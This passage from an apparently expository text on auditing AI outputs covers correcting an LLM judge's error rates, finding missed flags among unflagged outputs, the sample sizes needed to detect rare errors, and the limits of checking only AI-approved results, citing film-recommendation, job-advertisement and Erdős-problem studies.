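The Rogan–Gladen correction failed for films. The judge classified between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's recommendations as outside the catalogue, but after correction the rates for three of the four models were below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to the small calibration set, which contained only three films from outside the catalogue.

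Those three labels explain only part of the problem. The published figures imply that 40 of the 43 checked films were in the catalogue and that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The formula subtracts that rate from the judge's raw rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so a single mistaken rejection makes the first three negative.

The 2.5% is also probably too high, because of partial verification. Ravikumar used an automatic check of whether titles were in the catalogue to choose which ones humans would check. Films from outside the catalogue made up 7% of the human-checked sample, but less than 3% of any model's recommendations. Such a sample makes false alarms look too common, as in the first section's medical examples.

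Weighting by verdict avoids the negative rates. Three of the four films that the judge rejected were really outside the catalogue, and none of the 39 it accepted were. Applying these shares to the raw rates gives corrected rates of about 0.5% to 2.0%. These rates are still very uncertain because, with 39 accepted films checked, up to 7% of accepted films could be outside the catalogue at the 95% confidence level.

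### Finding misses among unflagged outputs

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, audited both flagged and unflagged outputs. A language model had read 35,618 job advertisements on LinkedIn and flagged those for remote work. When Farahat checked flagged advertisements against their text, about 95% were correct. But the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. (Measured against the employers' markings, 88% of the flags were correct, so the contrast does not depend on using two reference standards.)

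A team that read only flagged advertisements would have approved this model. A random sample of 250 from the whole set would have contained only about 18 misses. Farahat therefore grouped the advertisements by how likely the model was to flag that kind of job, and sampled flagged and unflagged ones from each group. The first 350 advertisements in the audit contained 62 misses.

The model tended to miss long advertisements that mentioned remote work only once, and those were often for better-paid jobs. Among comparable remote jobs, the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it identified. Using the model's labels, a researcher would estimate that remote jobs pay about 9% more than others. After correction, the estimate was about 15%. Roughly two-thirds of the underestimate came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed.

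Farahat also hid the salaries from the people and models that assigned the reference labels. In an earlier round, a person had labelled some advertisements with the salary visible, and those labels varied with pay about three times as steeply as labels assigned without seeing it. Farahat calls this difference suggestive but not conclusive. It is still a reason to hide an AI system's verdict from reviewers, since seeing it may influence their own.

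Finding misses takes more checks as models improve. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) finds that the minimum number of labelled answers needed to detect that a model's confidence is wrong is about one divided by the error rate. With a 1% error rate, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of finding no error. If one in 1,000 unflagged outputs is wrong, a team needs to check about 1,000 of them to expect to find one miss.

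Wang also proves that a judge cannot replace these labels entirely. A well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical answers, confidence scores and judge verdicts, and only the true answers distinguish them. This is a worst-case result, so a judge can still be useful in practice, but the team needs some true answers to find out whether it is.

### When people check only what the AI approved

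Google DeepMind's 2026 study of 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős may be a real one-sided audit. Its research agent, Aletheia, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), AI screening came first and human experts evaluated the results afterwards. The study classified 13 problems as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions that the system found autonomously, and for the other eight it located solutions already in the literature. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four open problems solved autonomously.)

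It is unclear whether experts graded any of the answers that the AI screening rejected. If they did not, nobody knows how many correct proofs the screening threw away, and the 13 problems that the study addressed are only a minimum. Experts could estimate the number of correct proofs lost by grading a random sample of the rejected ones. If they graded 60 and found none correct, up to about 5% of the rejected proofs could still be correct at the 95% confidence level. If there were 500 rejected proofs, that would be up to about 25 correct ones, nearly twice the 13 problems addressed.

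*From Solvers to Research* gives another reason not to read 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The count combines new proofs with solutions found in the literature, and a database listed the 700 problems as open, but experts had not confirmed that they were.

In other settings, reviewers record only approvals and leave everything else unmarked. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. Their method represents the difference between the preferred and rejected answers as a direction in a mathematical space. It matches a chosen share of the unreviewed comparisons to human-verified ones with similar directions, and reverses the judge's choice in the unreviewed comparisons that match poorly.

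Zhang and colleagues report that this improved agreement with human preferences on several benchmarks. Their proof assumes that comparisons people agree with point in similar directions and that the judge's mistakes do not. It also requires the matched share to be no larger than the share of verdicts people would agree with. That second share is close to what an audit is meant to measure. If reviewers verified mostly easy comparisons, good verdicts on hard questions might match poorly, and the method would reverse them.

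Approvals alone are not enough to calculate an error rate. If reviewers approve 300 of 1,000 outputs and leave 700 unmarked, those 300 may be the only correct outputs, or they may be a third of 900 correct outputs. Checking a random 100 of the unmarked outputs would distinguish these cases, because reviewers would find no correct outputs in the first case and about 86 in the second.
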